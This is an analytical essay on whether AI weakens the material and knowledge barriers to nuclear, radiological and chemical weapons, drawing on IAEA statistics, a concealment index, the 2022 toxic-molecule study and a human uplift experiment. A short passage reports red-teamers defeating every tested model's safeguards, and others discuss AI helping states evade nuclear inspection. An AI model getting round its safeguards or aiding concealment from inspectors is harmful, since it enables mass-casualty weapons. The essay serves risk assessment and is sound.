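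Governments reported 236 incidents in 2025, up from 147 the year before and above the long-run average of about 180 a year. Nuclear Engineering International attributes the rise to late reports of older events. Over the whole period, 359 incidents were known or likely to be connected with trafficking or malicious use.

Thirty years without a kilogram-scale seizure is encouraging, but seizures count only the smugglers who were caught, and the IAEA doesn't know how many sales have succeeded. Reporting is voluntary, and only 34 of the 145 participating states reported anything in 2025, although many of the others may have had nothing to report. The figures are consistent with nobody outside governments having enough material for a bomb, but they can't show that the annual chance of a terrorist bomb is below 1 in 12,500.

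### Why the barrier is higher for terrorists than for states

A terrorist group can't build an enrichment plant or a reactor in secret, so it would have to steal fissile material, buy it or receive it from a government. Most writers on nuclear terrorism accept this. The political scientist Graham Allison has argued that terrorists could make their own, but Hymans notes that Allison's evidence includes an estimate by the thriller writer Tom Clancy. Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists but never came close to making its own material.

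Designing a nuclear weapon is probably easier for terrorists than for a state. The physicists in the Livermore experiment had to design a weapon with a yield large and predictable enough to impress other governments. Wellerstein observes that a terrorist might be satisfied with a much smaller explosion in the right place, and that the experiment is therefore a poor guide to what terrorists could do. Terrorists would also need only one bomb. Both differences reduce the knowledge required and leave the material as the main obstacle, as the premise claims.

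Even with stolen material, a group would have to assemble a weapon without a test or experienced designers, and without killing its own members in the process. Iraq couldn't do this with a government's resources. Selden, who spent the rest of his career in weapons work, thought a terrorist bomb was possible for a group that was "really technically savvy" and had a lot of resources. But a group can attempt these steps only after it has the material, and no group is known to have obtained it.

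Experts have underestimated this barrier before. In 1982 the economist Thomas Schelling predicted that some organization other than a national government might acquire a few nuclear weapons in that decade or the 1990s. As far as anyone knows, none did. His mistake is more informative than the failed forecasts of chemical and biological attacks because it has a known physical explanation.

A government could still remove the barrier at once by handing over weapons material. China may have done so deliberately in 1982, by giving Pakistan enough enriched uranium for a bomb. No treaty or plant inspection stops a nuclear-armed state from doing the same for another government or a group it favours. The fear of being blamed would restrain it, and an AI model has little bearing on that.

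### Joy's essay and Bostrom's easy nukes

The contrast between weapons that need rare materials and technologies that need only knowledge is older than language models. Bill Joy, then chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, applied it to robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in his *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000). He warned that these technologies would not require "large facilities or rare raw materials" and that knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" (passage reproduced on a University of Washington course page).

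Joy also worried about self-replication, which The Register (2000) described as his main concern. His essay thus contained both of the ideas that AI companies now use to put biology first, but he presented them as a forecast about technologies still in development. The claim that knowledge alone was enough was too strong for the biology of 2000, as Aum Shinrikyo's failure had shown.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom later turned the contrast into a thought experiment about "easy nukes". In a passage quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had discovered that anyone could make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments might respond by banning nuclear physics, or by trying to eliminate all glass, metal or electric current.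 If that failed, societies might break up into factions that fought civil wars with nuclear weapons.

Bostrom argues that people were lucky that a nuclear bomb needs material so hard to make. Nobody knew this before the research began, and the next dangerous discovery might not need anything like it. Hanson doubted that technology is moving the world toward a state in which such destructive weapons are easy to make, and he worried about the downsides of the powerful government needed to guard against it.

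Bostrom's "easy nukes" thought experiment is flawed as support for the premise, because his imaginary bomb needs neither rare material nor skilled engineers. It shows how much we depend on those two barriers together, but not how much we depend on the scarcity of material alone. If every hardware shop sold enriched uranium but turning it into a bomb still took an expert team, the world would be more dangerous than ours and much safer than the one Bostrom imagines. The record of states that had the material suggests that the need for expertise makes a large difference.

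### Radioactive sources are a different case

Anthropic applied its argument about materials to radiological weapons as well as nuclear ones. But radioactive sources are spread across thousands of sites and travel by road between them, because hospitals use them to treat cancer and industry uses them to inspect welds and measure materials. These sources account for most of the material that goes missing. Sixty percent of the incidents in the IAEA's database involved non-nuclear radioactive material, about four times the share that involved nuclear material such as uranium and plutonium.

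Governments have reported 730 thefts and attempted thefts of radioactive material since 1993, about 400 of them during transport. In more than 59 percent of the transport cases, the material is still missing. Other radioactive sources are lost by accident, and some end up in scrap yards, where they can be melted down with scrap and contaminate new metal goods. Because owners regularly lose such material, it is not a chokepoint in the way plutonium is.

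However, most stolen radioactive sources are not very dangerous. The Japan Atomic Energy Agency summarizes the 20 thefts that governments reported for 2024. Eighteen involved industrial sources in the two least harmful of the IAEA's five categories, and ten of those sources were still missing. The other two thefts involved stronger sources, and authorities recovered both. Powerful sources are therefore harder to obtain than one would infer from the number of thefts, but obtaining one still doesn't require a reactor or an enrichment plant.

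Radiological material is available, yet the terrorism database has only 12 radiological attacks. Lack of interest is a likelier explanation than lack of material, since a dirty bomb would probably kill few people. Scarce material is therefore not a good reason for a short radiological entry, though there may be others. Gupta and colleagues also found an uplift for radiological attacks, which is a reason not to assume that AI adds nothing to the risk.

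### How large the contrast with biology and chemistry is

Biological and chemical weapons need materials too. *AI and Cheap Weapons* compares them with nuclear weapons more fully than either OpenAI or Anthropic does. It argues that someone who wanted a nuclear weapon would still face the physical costs of enrichment and large-scale manufacturing, even with free technical advice. In biology, a non-state group can afford a working laboratory and a first sample, and the main expense is expertise. Chemistry is somewhere in between, because governments closely control the ingredients of nerve agents, which have no commercial use, while industry produces chlorine in bulk.

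The claim about biology depends on how one classifies failures. *AI and Cheap Weapons* treats Aum Shinrikyo's harmless anthrax as a failure of knowledge, because the cult grew a vaccine strain and hoped it would kill. It was equally a failure to obtain the right material. A knowledgeable adviser could have told the cult that the strain was harmless, but the cult would still have had to obtain a different one.

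A similar ambiguity affects chemical weapons. Aum, a private group, obtained what it needed to make sarin, which no private group has done for a nuclear weapon. But it did so before the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997, so its success is weak evidence about current controls.

Two differences still make the nuclear barrier higher. A living agent multiplies, so a person needs to obtain only one sample, whereas every nuclear bomb uses up its own supply of fissile material. Companies also make DNA to order from a written sequence, but even a perfect description of plutonium doesn't help anyone make it without a reactor.

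The size of the gap varies a great deal within biology. Smallpox no longer occurs in nature, and officially only two laboratories hold the virus, so the material barrier to obtaining it would be more like the nuclear one than like the barrier to ricin, which comes from a common plant. Dennis offers a reason to expect at least the skill barrier to keep falling. Copying DNA in a laboratory once took a technician with "golden hands", and today it takes a machine and some training. Enriching uranium has not become routine in the same way, partly because governments work hard to prevent it.

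Past attacks give rough evidence of how hard the materials are to get. In each of the 31 biological attacks in the terrorism database, someone had obtained an agent of some kind, whereas no terrorist is known to have obtained enough fissile material for a bomb. But nearly all of those agents were noncontagious, and there is hardly any record of terrorists obtaining agents that could cause a pandemic.

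## Whether AI weakens the barriers to nuclear and chemical weapons

The third premise of the companies' argument, that AI supplies mainly knowledge, is obviously true in the sense that a language model can't enrich uranium or deliver chemicals. But the argument also depends on knowledge being of little use in getting the material or in doing without it. A government that learned to make fissile material undetected would have overcome the barrier, as would an attacker who used a dangerous chemical already stored in someone else's tank.

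### Hiding a nuclear programme

Allison and Herzog make the most developed case that AI could weaken the barrier to nuclear weapons. Their two-part argument concerns governments rather than terrorists.

A nuclear programme needs people with rare skills, and Allison and Herzog think language models may soon replace some of them, both in designing a weapon and in running the plants that produce its material. A company could build such a model unintentionally. AI companies train their models to be good at mathematics, coding and science in general because customers pay for that, and some of the resulting abilities would also help a weapons programme.

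The second part is about concealment. Inspectors and intelligence agencies look for large plants, purchases of unusual parts and gaps in the accounts of nuclear material. If AI and 3D printing let a government make sensitive parts at home, it would place fewer suspicious orders. If computer simulation replaced some of its experiments, satellites would have less to detect. Some governments with advanced nuclear industries could build a bomb but choose not to, partly because they expect to be caught. Allison and Herzog worry that these governments would build one if they expected to get away with it.

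The companies' premise does not account for this possibility. A country with its own enrichment plant already has enough material and knowledge, so advice that made detection less likely would weaken the barrier without providing any material.

### An index with assumed values

To show how the balance might shift, Allison and Herzog define a Relative Advantage Index:

RAI(t) = P(t) − D(t)

P(t) stands for a government's ability to hide a programme at time t, and D(t) for everyone else's ability to find it. Both use an invented point scale. P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the index, P(t) − D(t), starts at −30. A negative index means that others' ability to find the programme exceeds the government's ability to hide it.

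P rises smoothly because commercial technology improves steadily, and it levels off as it approaches a cap of 120. D rises in steps because governments have usually improved detection only after a shock, such as the discovery of Iraq's secret programme in 1991. In the standard version, D rises to 55 in year 3 and to 59 in year 7. In the slowest AI scenario, P overtakes D after about 6.3 years, and the index reaches about +21 by year 10.

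Allison and Herzog convert the index into a risk by assuming that governments make an average of one secret attempt every twenty years. Detection is nearly certain when the index is well below zero, and its probability falls to a minimum of 10 percent when the index is well above zero.

| Scenario | Time for P to double at first | When P overtakes D | Chance of at least one undetected attempt in ten years |
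|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 36 months | Year 6.3 | 16% |
| Disruptive AI | 25 months | Year 4.4 | 23% |
| Transformative AI | 7 months | Year 1.1 | 33% |

A reader can reproduce these results almost exactly by hand. Once P has overtaken D, each year adds 0.05 attempts with a 90 percent chance of escaping detection, or 0.045 undetected attempts. In the slowest scenario, 3.7 years remain after P overtakes D, and 3.7 times 0.045 is 0.17, the expected number that Allison and Herzog report. The result therefore depends mostly on how many years remain after P overtakes D, and the date when that happens follows from numbers they chose. If P had started at 10 instead of 20, it would still be just below D in year 10 of the slowest scenario, and nearly all the risk would disappear.

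Scarce material appears in the model only as part of the reason for the cap on P, which is intended to reflect that even a superb design assistant can't get around physics or a plant's output. But D never rises above 59, so a cap of 120 doesn't stop P from passing it, while a cap of 50 always would. The model therefore can't help settle how much protection the scarcity of material gives, because Allison and Herzog built in the answer when they picked the cap.

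The paper acknowledges most of this. It calls the index a heuristic, an aid to thinking rather than a forecast, and uses several scenarios because nobody has the data to choose between them. The model doesn't measure anything, but it illustrates how something that improves steadily could overtake something that improves only after scandals, and could do so before the next scandal.

Allison and Herzog conclude from the scenarios that better inspection is worth investing in early, and that very fast AI would also require controls on the technology itself and fewer reasons for governments to want a bomb. This argument is less sensitive to the exact numbers. Three large improvements in detection, starting in the first year, cut the expected number of undetected attempts from 0.17 to 0.003 when AI is slow, but only from 0.40 to 0.39 when it is fast. If governments also became up to four times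 as likely to try once concealment was far ahead of detection, the fastest scenario would reach a 76 percent chance of at least one undetected attempt.

The model's assumed rate of attempts also doesn't separate countries that have nuclear experts from countries that lack them. One justification for the rate is that about ten technologically advanced countries know how to produce fissile material but have not built weapons. The model assigns each a 0.5 percent chance a year of starting in secret. These countries already have experts, so AI would matter to them as a way to hide a weapons program. AI would be useful as a substitute for experts in countries like Libya, which bought equipment but had few people to run it. The evidence about the two groups is different.

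### Why new technology has often failed to help

In *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, Montgomery, a political scientist at Reed College, expects the net effect of AI to be small. He points out that acquiring a technology is only the first of four stages. A government must also put it to use, fit it into a programme designed around something else, and cope with the reaction of other countries. Some earlier technologies have failed at each stage.

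Montgomery's main example is A.Q. Khan's network, where nuclear technology should have spread most easily. The plans Khan took from URENCO were incomplete, described a design the company had already abandoned, and didn't explain why the designers had chosen one material or dimension over another. Pakistan gave up a simpler centrifuge of its own to pursue Khan's. According to one estimate Montgomery cites, it took six years to complete the design, while countries that developed simpler centrifuges by themselves took an average of two. Because Khan's customers all needed the same parts, American and British intelligence could follow the orders. They tracked one cargo from the factory and had it stopped on its way to Libya in 2003.

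Montgomery concludes that the spread of this technology slowed proliferation. That probably goes too far, since Pakistan did get the bomb, and he accepts that North Korea used one of Khan's better designs to enlarge its stockpile. But governments have repeatedly bought a shortcut and then lost years on it, which should lower confidence that AI will speed up proliferation just because it is available.

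Whether AI fits the pattern depends on why the shortcuts failed. Allison and Herzog answer that AI differs from centrifuge parts because it is a general commercial product that skilled people in most countries already use. A stronger point for their side is that Khan's customers had drawings and nobody to explain them, whereas a language model can answer questions. It could supply some of the tacit knowledge that nobody bothered to write down, but not a precision-engineering industry or a ruler who lets scientists do their work. Hymans found that bad management had caused more programmes to fail than missing information had. So AI may well help countries put a technology to use, and more than blueprints did, but help much less with the rest of a programme.

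AI also helps the people looking for secret programmes. The IAEA has begun to use language models to process reports from governments. The models run on computers cut off from outside networks, and staff make all the decisions. Other systems search satellite images and trade records for anomalies. Some evidence of a secret programme is hard to hide, even with clever design. Montgomery notes that an enrichment plant gives off as much heat with 3D-printed parts as with conventionally made ones, and heat probably revealed a secret North Korean site.

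Results so far are mixed, though. In one American pilot project that Montgomery describes, a program that searched news articles missed known proliferation risks. Politics also slows adoption. According to the European Leadership Network's *The NPT can't ignore emerging technologies anymore*, members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty sidelined using new technology for tasks such as detection when they met in 2025. This is at least consistent with the assumption that detection improves in occasional steps.

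Little of this applies to terrorists, who would have to get their material from a government's stocks. The premise is strongest here, because advice about physics can't supply plutonium. The remaining weak point is the people who guard it. NTI (2025), a US nonprofit that works on nuclear security, warns that AI and large collections of personal data could make attacks on the staff responsible for nuclear security easier, and it includes a higher risk of nuclear terrorism among the dangers of new technology. Better information could therefore bring someone closer to the material without teaching them any nuclear science. This concern is sensible, but it is an expert judgement, and nobody has estimated the size of the risk.

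### Forty thousand toxic molecules

The best-known evidence on chemical weapons predates ChatGPT. In March 2022 Fabio Urbina, Filippa Lentzos, Cédric Invernizzi and Sean Ekins published a short article, *Dual Use of Artificial-Intelligence-Powered Drug Discovery*. Their model proposed molecules as possible medicines and marked down any it predicted would be toxic. As an experiment, they reversed this scoring to favor toxic molecules. In under six hours the model proposed some 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic. Some were known chemical weapons and many were new, but the team made none of them.

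The article alarmed people and is still a standard citation. It showed that a small change can make a useful tool dangerous. It is much weaker evidence about attacks, because a shortage of poisons was never the main obstacle. The first nerve agents, discovered in the 1930s, still work. Aum Shinrikyo used one nearly sixty years after its discovery and struggled with purity and delivery. A group that can't make one known agent properly gains nothing from 40,000 alternatives. The toxicity of those alternatives was also only predicted, and some may be impossible to make or may break down too quickly to hurt anyone.

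A new molecule would be more useful to a government because inspectors and detectors might not recognize it, though it would be just as illegal as an old one. In 2020 members of the Chemical Weapons Convention added four entries to its list of the most dangerous chemicals, and there is still little public information about how the agents they cover behave.

Defenders may gain at least as much from this kind of model as attackers do. OPCW's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a report by a working group of the organization's scientific advisers, recommends using AI to predict the properties of chemicals related to known agents, so that detectors can identify them before anyone uses them. The software is good at searching large sets of chemicals, which is useful to defenders because they have to cover thousands of these related chemicals, while an attacker needs only one poison.

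### Ingredients, handling and delivery

The working group began in January 2025, a few months after the OPCW and Morocco held a conference in Rabat on AI and the treaty (OPCW, 2025). According to the group's report, illegal production of nerve agents has historically been hard because it required the practical skill to fix problems and scale up production, as well as equipment, suppliers and the right ingredients (precursors).

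Precursors are the closest thing chemical weapons have to a material chokepoint. The treaty sorts toxic chemicals and their precursors into three lists, with the tightest rules for those that have few peaceful uses. Governments declare what their industries make and trade, inspectors visit plants, and the OPCW checks whether one country's declared exports match another's declared imports. About 90 countries send declarations, which range from half a page to more than 2,000 pages. Nearly a third don't use the standard format, and some write by hand, so staff have to type in the data. The working group thinks AI could take over much of this work and catch more mismatches between declared exports and imports.

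However, these controls cover only the chemicals on the list. The working group warns that software for planning chemical production might suggest ways around the listed precursors, and it wants the OPCW to use the same software first to find the gaps and decide what else to monitor. Nuclear weapons have no equivalent weakness, because there is no uncontrolled substitute for enriched uranium or plutonium. The premise that AI does not help people get past controls on materials is therefore less secure for chemical weapons than for nuclear terrorism, since people with the right knowledge may sometimes be able to avoid the controlled chemicals. Nobody knows how often this would work in practice. The working group reviewed research and heard from experts, but it did not test whether anyone could do it.

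Handling the chemicals is the next obstacle, since someone who makes a nerve agent in a makeshift laboratory may be poisoned by it. Automation might change this. In a "cloud laboratory", a customer sends instructions over the internet and the company's robots do the experiment, so the customer never touches a chemical. The working group cites a RAND study that identified 15 organizations offering such a service. It warns that authorities who watch for purchases of chemicals and equipment would have incomplete information if people worked this way.

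The danger is probably modest for now. The company running the laboratory can see every job, and it can check who its customers are and refuse suspicious requests, as the working group recommends. These laboratories also look like more of a concern for biology, because they specialize in running many experiments, whereas a chemical attack needs poison in quantity.

How much the shortage of practical skill protects us is disputed. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complicated chemical syntheses to make an explosive. They use the case to draw a conclusion about biology, but it is more direct evidence about chemistry. If a determined person could already do such work without a language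 model, though, the model has less to add. However, nerve agents leave less room for error than explosives do.

AI seems to make the least difference to delivery, because advice doesn't give an attacker military rockets like those that helped make the Ghouta attack so much deadlier than the one in Tokyo.

### How good AI models are at chemistry

The companies' tests mostly concern biology, so the better evidence on chemistry comes from other sources. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, compares models with people who hold doctorates or have similar experience. The institute wrote more than 280 open-ended questions in each of chemistry and biology. The human experts scored 48 percent in chemistry and 38 percent in biology. The best models scored about 60 percent higher than the biologists, and the institute described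 the models' performance in chemistry as quickly catching up.

This gives some support to OpenAI's practice of using biology tests to decide on protections for both biology and chemistry, which is safe if models master biology first. But part of the difference arises because the chemists scored higher on their test than the biologists did on theirs. A model that scored 61 percent on both tests would be 60 percent ahead of the biologists but only 27 percent ahead of the chemists. The gap between the models' chemistry and their biology may therefore be smaller than it looks.

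The institute also tests troubleshooting, which is closer to the practical skill that small groups have lacked. Every leading model it tested beat the experts at diagnosing problems in experiments, and the best scored almost 90 percent higher. The expert score it gives for this comparison, 44 percent, came from biologists. Chemists scored 38 percent on their own troubleshooting questions. One of the three long tasks in which models write complete laboratory instructions is also in chemistry, but the institute describes laboratory checks only for the biology instructions.

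Doing chemistry is harder for AI models than answering questions about it. *Crucible* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models access to 75 pieces of specialist software and set them 1,078 tasks, from designing molecules to interpreting measurements. The best model scored 0.545 out of 1. The two hardest areas were improving an experiment over repeated rounds and planning how to make a chemical, which is the skill most relevant to weapons. The models often ran the software correctly but still submitted answers that made no chemical sense.

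A chemist might not beat a score of 0.545, since the human experts in the British tests got fewer than half the marks. The kind of mistake is more informative than the score, because a trained chemist would notice an impossible answer and ask again, while a novice might act on it. As long as models make such errors, they are likely to help people who already know some chemistry more than beginners, yet the companies' thresholds for known weapons refer to beginners. The advantage of knowing chemistry may not last, since Liu and colleagues found that stronger models made better use of the software.

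Some developers rely on much simpler tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) assesses the Beam model's chemical risk with a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. The report cautions that a high score would not demonstrate an ability to make or use a chemical weapon. A low score probably wouldn't be very reassuring either, because the test leaves out the follow-up questions a person could ask the model.

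A capable model may still refuse to help. *onepot-Bench 0* (2026), a set of chemistry tests, includes one that measures refusals for chemicals ranging from harmless ones to banned drugs and chemical weapons. The AI Security Institute got past the safeguards of every leading model it tested. Within six months, the time an expert needed to defeat the protections against biological misuse rose from 10 minutes on one system to more than seven hours on another. The institute often found the safeguards against other harmful requests much easier to defeat.

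The paper doesn't give a separate figure for chemistry, but its finding suggests that putting biology first has a drawback. Companies have built their strongest filters for biological questions. If their chemistry filters are weaker, a model could be easier to misuse for chemical weapons even if, in principle, it adds less to the chemical danger than to the biological one. A ranking of the two weapons by what AI contributes would have to consider the strength of the safeguards as well as the science.

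### Chemicals that are already in place

An attacker who targets a chemical plant doesn't need to make, buy or transport a poison, because the plant already stores one in bulk, as the Bhopal plant did. Precursor controls don't prevent such an attack, since the plant's owner holds the chemical legally.

This matters for the premise because computers run modern plants, and breaking into computers takes mainly knowledge. Hacking has caused physical damage before. Montgomery mentions Stuxnet, the computer virus that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment. AI models have become much better at hacking. In the AI Security Institute's tests, their success rate on apprentice-level tasks rose from about 10 percent in early 2024 to 50 percent in 2025, when a model first completed tasks meant for someone with ten years' experience. Those models still struggled with long, multi-stage attacks, but newer ones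 are far more capable. Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* that Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in software.

An attacker who gets into a company's network would still have to do much more to cause a deadly release. Plants differ, and many have protections that don't depend on software, such as mechanical valves and barriers that contain a spill. Stuxnet damaged machines but did not cause a mass poisoning, and it is generally thought to have been the work of governments. So the evidence for this route is indirect. It consists of rapid progress in hacking and the record of industrial accidents, and there is little evidence of how often hacking could cause such accidents.

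The route is also easy to overlook because it falls between two risk categories, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. Tests of chemical knowledge miss it, though a test of hacking might detect the skill. Most safety frameworks cover cyberattacks, so companies may already be watching for the relevant ability, but their estimates of how bad a cyberattack might be could still leave out chemical harm, such as a poisoned neighbourhood.

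Expert meetings can also leave out chemical weapons. In April 2026, more than 100 specialists met at Asilomar in California to discuss AI and nuclear and biological weapons. Yet Herzog and colleagues, who describe the meeting, also report that several AI companies had added restrictions because they could not rule out that their models would help novices develop chemical or biological weapons.

### Which barriers AI touches

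The premise that AI supplies knowledge and leaves materials alone turns out to hold for some attackers and not for others.

| Barrier | Who might benefit | What AI could change | How well this is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a secret nuclear programme | Governments with advanced nuclear industries | Easier hiding, but also better inspection | A model with assumed numbers |
| Skill to produce fissile material | Less advanced governments | Expert advice on demand | Plausible, though earlier shortcuts often failed |
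| Access to existing fissile material | Terrorists | Very little, except perhaps by exposing guards | A warning from experts |
| Design of a new poison | Mainly governments | Many more candidates | Demonstrated on a computer in 2022 |
| Planning and troubleshooting in chemistry | Small groups with some training | Better plans and fewer failures | Good tests of ordinary chemistry |
| Controlled precursors | Small groups and governments | Possible ways around the lists | Expert judgement |
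| Delivery of a chemical weapon | Small groups | Little | The record of past attacks |
| Security of chemical plants | Skilled hackers, and perhaps less skilled ones | Use of chemicals already on site | Indirect evidence only |

The premise holds for nuclear terrorism, so a company that worries mainly about individuals and small groups has a decent reason to keep its nuclear entry short. That reason doesn't extend to state programmes, which Anthropic's 2025 policy covered. AI might weaken the nuclear barrier most for states, though the evidence so far consists of an argument and some assumed numbers.

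If AI is dangerous in biology because it gives knowledge to people who lack it, the same is true in chemistry, where the ingredients are easier to get than plutonium. This is a reason not to rank chemical weapons below biological ones. A company can still rank them lower because they would do less harm, but it can't also claim that AI helps less with chemical weapons unless it has measured the difference.

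## What studies comparing AI help across all the weapon types have found

Few studies have measured how much AI helps with weapons other than biological ones, which is necessary to show that it helps more with biological weapons. Gupta and colleagues list ten earlier studies that tested AI uplift with human participants. Nine dealt entirely or mainly with biology, and their results ranged from no significant uplift to a fourfold gain in novices' accuracy on computer-based tasks. The tenth, a 2024 Anthropic trial with 30 participants, mixed all four weapon types and found no significant uplift.

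Since 2025, an experiment, a survey of specialists and a set of company tests have each used a single method to compare several types of weapon, and none puts biological weapons clearly first.

### The Amazon and Nemesys experiment

Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and Nemesys Insights, published the experiment in July 2026. They invited more than 7,000 people, mainly through universities and social media, and ended up with 527 participants by their count. For three of the weapons, participants had to have taken at least one college course in a relevant science but not finished a degree in it. The nuclear task had no minimum coursework because it involved smuggling and a first course in nuclear physics teaches little about weapons.

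Each participant played a fictional attacker with an assigned target and wrote a plan. For chemical, biological and radiological weapons, the plan had to aim at harming at least 100 people. For nuclear weapons, the aim was to acquire enough material for one bomb and move it across a border. The participants worked in three groups:

- One group planned for six hours with internet search and no AI model.
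- Another planned for six hours with an AI model that its developer had not yet released.
- The last group planned for six hours with internet search, then came back for four hours on a second day to revise its plans with the model.

This allowed two comparisons. "Generative" uplift is the difference between plans written with the model and plans written without it. "Revisionist" uplift is the improvement in the last group's plans between the first day and the second. No group revised its plans without AI, so some of that improvement could have come from four extra hours and a fresh look.

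At least two technical experts and two operational experts graded each plan. The technical experts had advanced training in the relevant science or long experience with weapons or reactors, and the operational experts knew about terrorism, policing or the military. None of them knew which plans had been made with AI help. They scored each stage of a plan and estimated the chance that the whole plan would work.

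A gain counted as material uplift only if it passed two tests on the same measure. It had to be statistically significant after correcting for the number of measures, since a few would otherwise look significant by chance. It also had to be at least 10 percent of the measure's scale, or ten percentage points for an estimated probability. Both tests applied to new and revised plans.

| | Chemical | Biological | Radiological | Nuclear |
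|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material uplift confirmed | No | No | Yes | No |
| AI-assisted plans rated expert-level or better | 69% | 19% | 68% | 26% |
| Chance of mass casualties, technical experts | 11% | 2.6% | 21% | Not assessed |
| Chance of mass casualties, operational experts | 19% | 19.6% | 21% | Not assessed |

Gupta and colleagues report that only radiological weapons passed the threshold, and only slightly. Biological weapons showed the least uplift. For chemical weapons, the model brought no confirmed gain in the science, but it improved the operational side of revised plans by almost enough to count as a gain.

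Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. The group sizes add up to 531 participants instead of 527, a difference too small to affect the results. The paper also gives a total of 67 experts but lists 46 technical and 32 operational ones, which makes 78. This is probably because the radiological and nuclear panels, with 11 members each, were largely the same people, and counting them once gives 67.

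### What the ratings measure

The expert-level ratings apply only to plans that people wrote or revised with the model, so they measure how good those plans were, not how much the model improved them. Chemistry had the highest share of expert-level plans but no confirmed scientific uplift, which suggests that people with a search engine also wrote fairly good chemical plans. The ratings are also hard to compare across weapons, because different specialists graded the plans for each weapon and may have had different standards.

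The estimated chances of mass casualties have a similar problem. The paper's main table reports only the lower of the two panels' estimates: 11 percent for chemical weapons, 2.6 percent for biological and 21 percent for radiological. The operational experts thought the three were almost equally likely to succeed. The low ranking of biological weapons therefore depends on a panel of only 12 technical specialists, though they are probably the better judges of whether a biological weapon would work.

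None of these percentages should be read as real odds. Gupta and colleagues looked up 387 past chemical plots in START's database and found that 11, about 3 percent, caused 100 or more casualties. None of the 42 radiological plots did. The experts gave much higher odds to students with a few hours to plan.

The goals also favoured the radiological plans. The biological goal was to cause 100 serious infections, while the radiological goal was to expose 100 people to dangerous radiation, whether or not they became ill. So a 21 percent rating for "mass casualties" refers to a milder outcome for radiological plans than for biological ones.

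### Why biology came last

The test for material uplift partly explains this result, because it required a gain of ten percentage points. The technical experts gave the biological plans made with the model's help a 7 percent chance of releasing the agent as intended and a 2.6 percent chance of causing mass casualties. Biology therefore could not have passed on either measure, even if people without the model had had no chance at all. It could still have passed on others, such as the accuracy of a single stage, but a model that doubled the chance of a successful attack from 1.3 to 2.6 percent would have failed the test.

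The model's safeguards may also be part of the explanation. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), an Amazon safety report, probably describes the same experiment. It has several of the same authors, the same consultancy and the same radiological finding, but it gives the number of participants as nearly 800. Krishna and colleagues take the low results for the other three weapons as confirmation that Amazon's existing safety systems work. If they are right, some safeguards were on during the test, and biology might have come last because the model refused more biological questions.

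For each weapon, at least 96 percent of the AI-assisted plans involved some technical instruction from the model. But Gupta and colleagues don't report how often the model refused requests about each weapon, so nobody can tell from the results whether it had less information about biological weapons or refused more requests about them.

Krishna and colleagues ran automated tests on Nova 2.0 Lite that would have suggested a different order of weapon types. The model correctly answered about 82 percent of multiple-choice questions on hazardous biology and 71 percent of those on hazardous chemistry. On a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, it scored 29 percent, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent. If this was the model in the experiment, a company that relied on these scores would have concentrated on biology and missed the radiological uplift. This is a reason to doubt OpenAI's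 practice of using biology tests as indicators for chemical weapons, though results from one model can't settle the question.

The experiment also left out the biological weapons that worry the companies most. Participants had to use an agent that doesn't spread from person to person. The threshold was 100 casualties, so a plan that would harm 100 people counted as much as one that would start a pandemic. The low biological result is therefore evidence about weapons that behave like anthrax, but only weak evidence about contagious ones.

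### One model and one kind of attacker

Newer models may do better in biology than Nova 2.0 Lite, the model in the experiment. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 could give a malicious actor significant uplift, meaning abilities that the person couldn't find anywhere else. Anthropic also judged that a later model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Both models are more capable than Nova 2.0 Lite, but neither judgement includes a radiological comparison. A better model might help more with all four weapon types and leave their order unchanged.

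Gupta and colleagues excluded people with more training because such people can already plan an attack, so including them could make existing skill look like uplift. This choice follows from most safety frameworks' focus on whether a model newly enables beginners. But it also excludes people who might gain more from AI because they can understand and use its answers. According to Anthropic, the Mythos 5 model without safeguards can significantly help well-resourced attackers, and the experiment included no such participants.

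Nobody carried out any part of a plan, so the results depend on experts' guesses about what would have happened, including how much a beginner's lack of tacit knowledge would matter. The experts were supposed to take feasibility into account, but a clear and complete plan is likely to get a high score whether or not its writer could carry it out.

Amazon responded to the radiological result by adding examples of the problem to the model's training and tightening its filters. When the team repeated the test, the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. The public never used the version that had shown uplift. This is a good argument for testing all four weapon types, since a company that tested only biology would have had no reason to make the fix.

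### The Vienna survey

*Revolution or Evolution?* (Bajema and Zarka, 2025) reports on a year-long project, funded by the US Defense Department, for the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The team interviewed experts, held a workshop and sent out a survey of about 150 questions. The survey covered each weapon from research through production to delivery, and asked specialists what they expect from AI over the next five to ten years. It did not measure what AI actually does. Radiological weapons were not included.

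Respondents answered only for the weapons they knew about, so the number of answers varied by question. Most core questions had 20 to 42 answers for nuclear weapons, 29 to 53 for biological weapons and 17 to 34 for chemical weapons. The respondents came mostly from the United States and allied countries.

They broadly agreed that AI is "an accelerator, not an equaliser", meaning that it speeds up the work of people who already have skills and money but doesn't bring beginners up to their level. Many of the experts interviewed said that someone who needs AI to answer basic technical questions is probably in no position to act on the answers. In biology and chemistry, Bajema and Zarka expect state programmes and people with intermediate expertise to gain the most, such as a scientist who knows the field but has never worked on weapons.

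If that is right, the companies' thresholds for known weapons and the Amazon experiment focus on the wrong people. A beginner might gain little from a model that would save a trained chemist months of work. The companies could reply that there are far more beginners than trained chemists, so even a small gain for each beginner might matter more in total. That depends on how many people in each group want to hurt anyone, which the survey didn't estimate.

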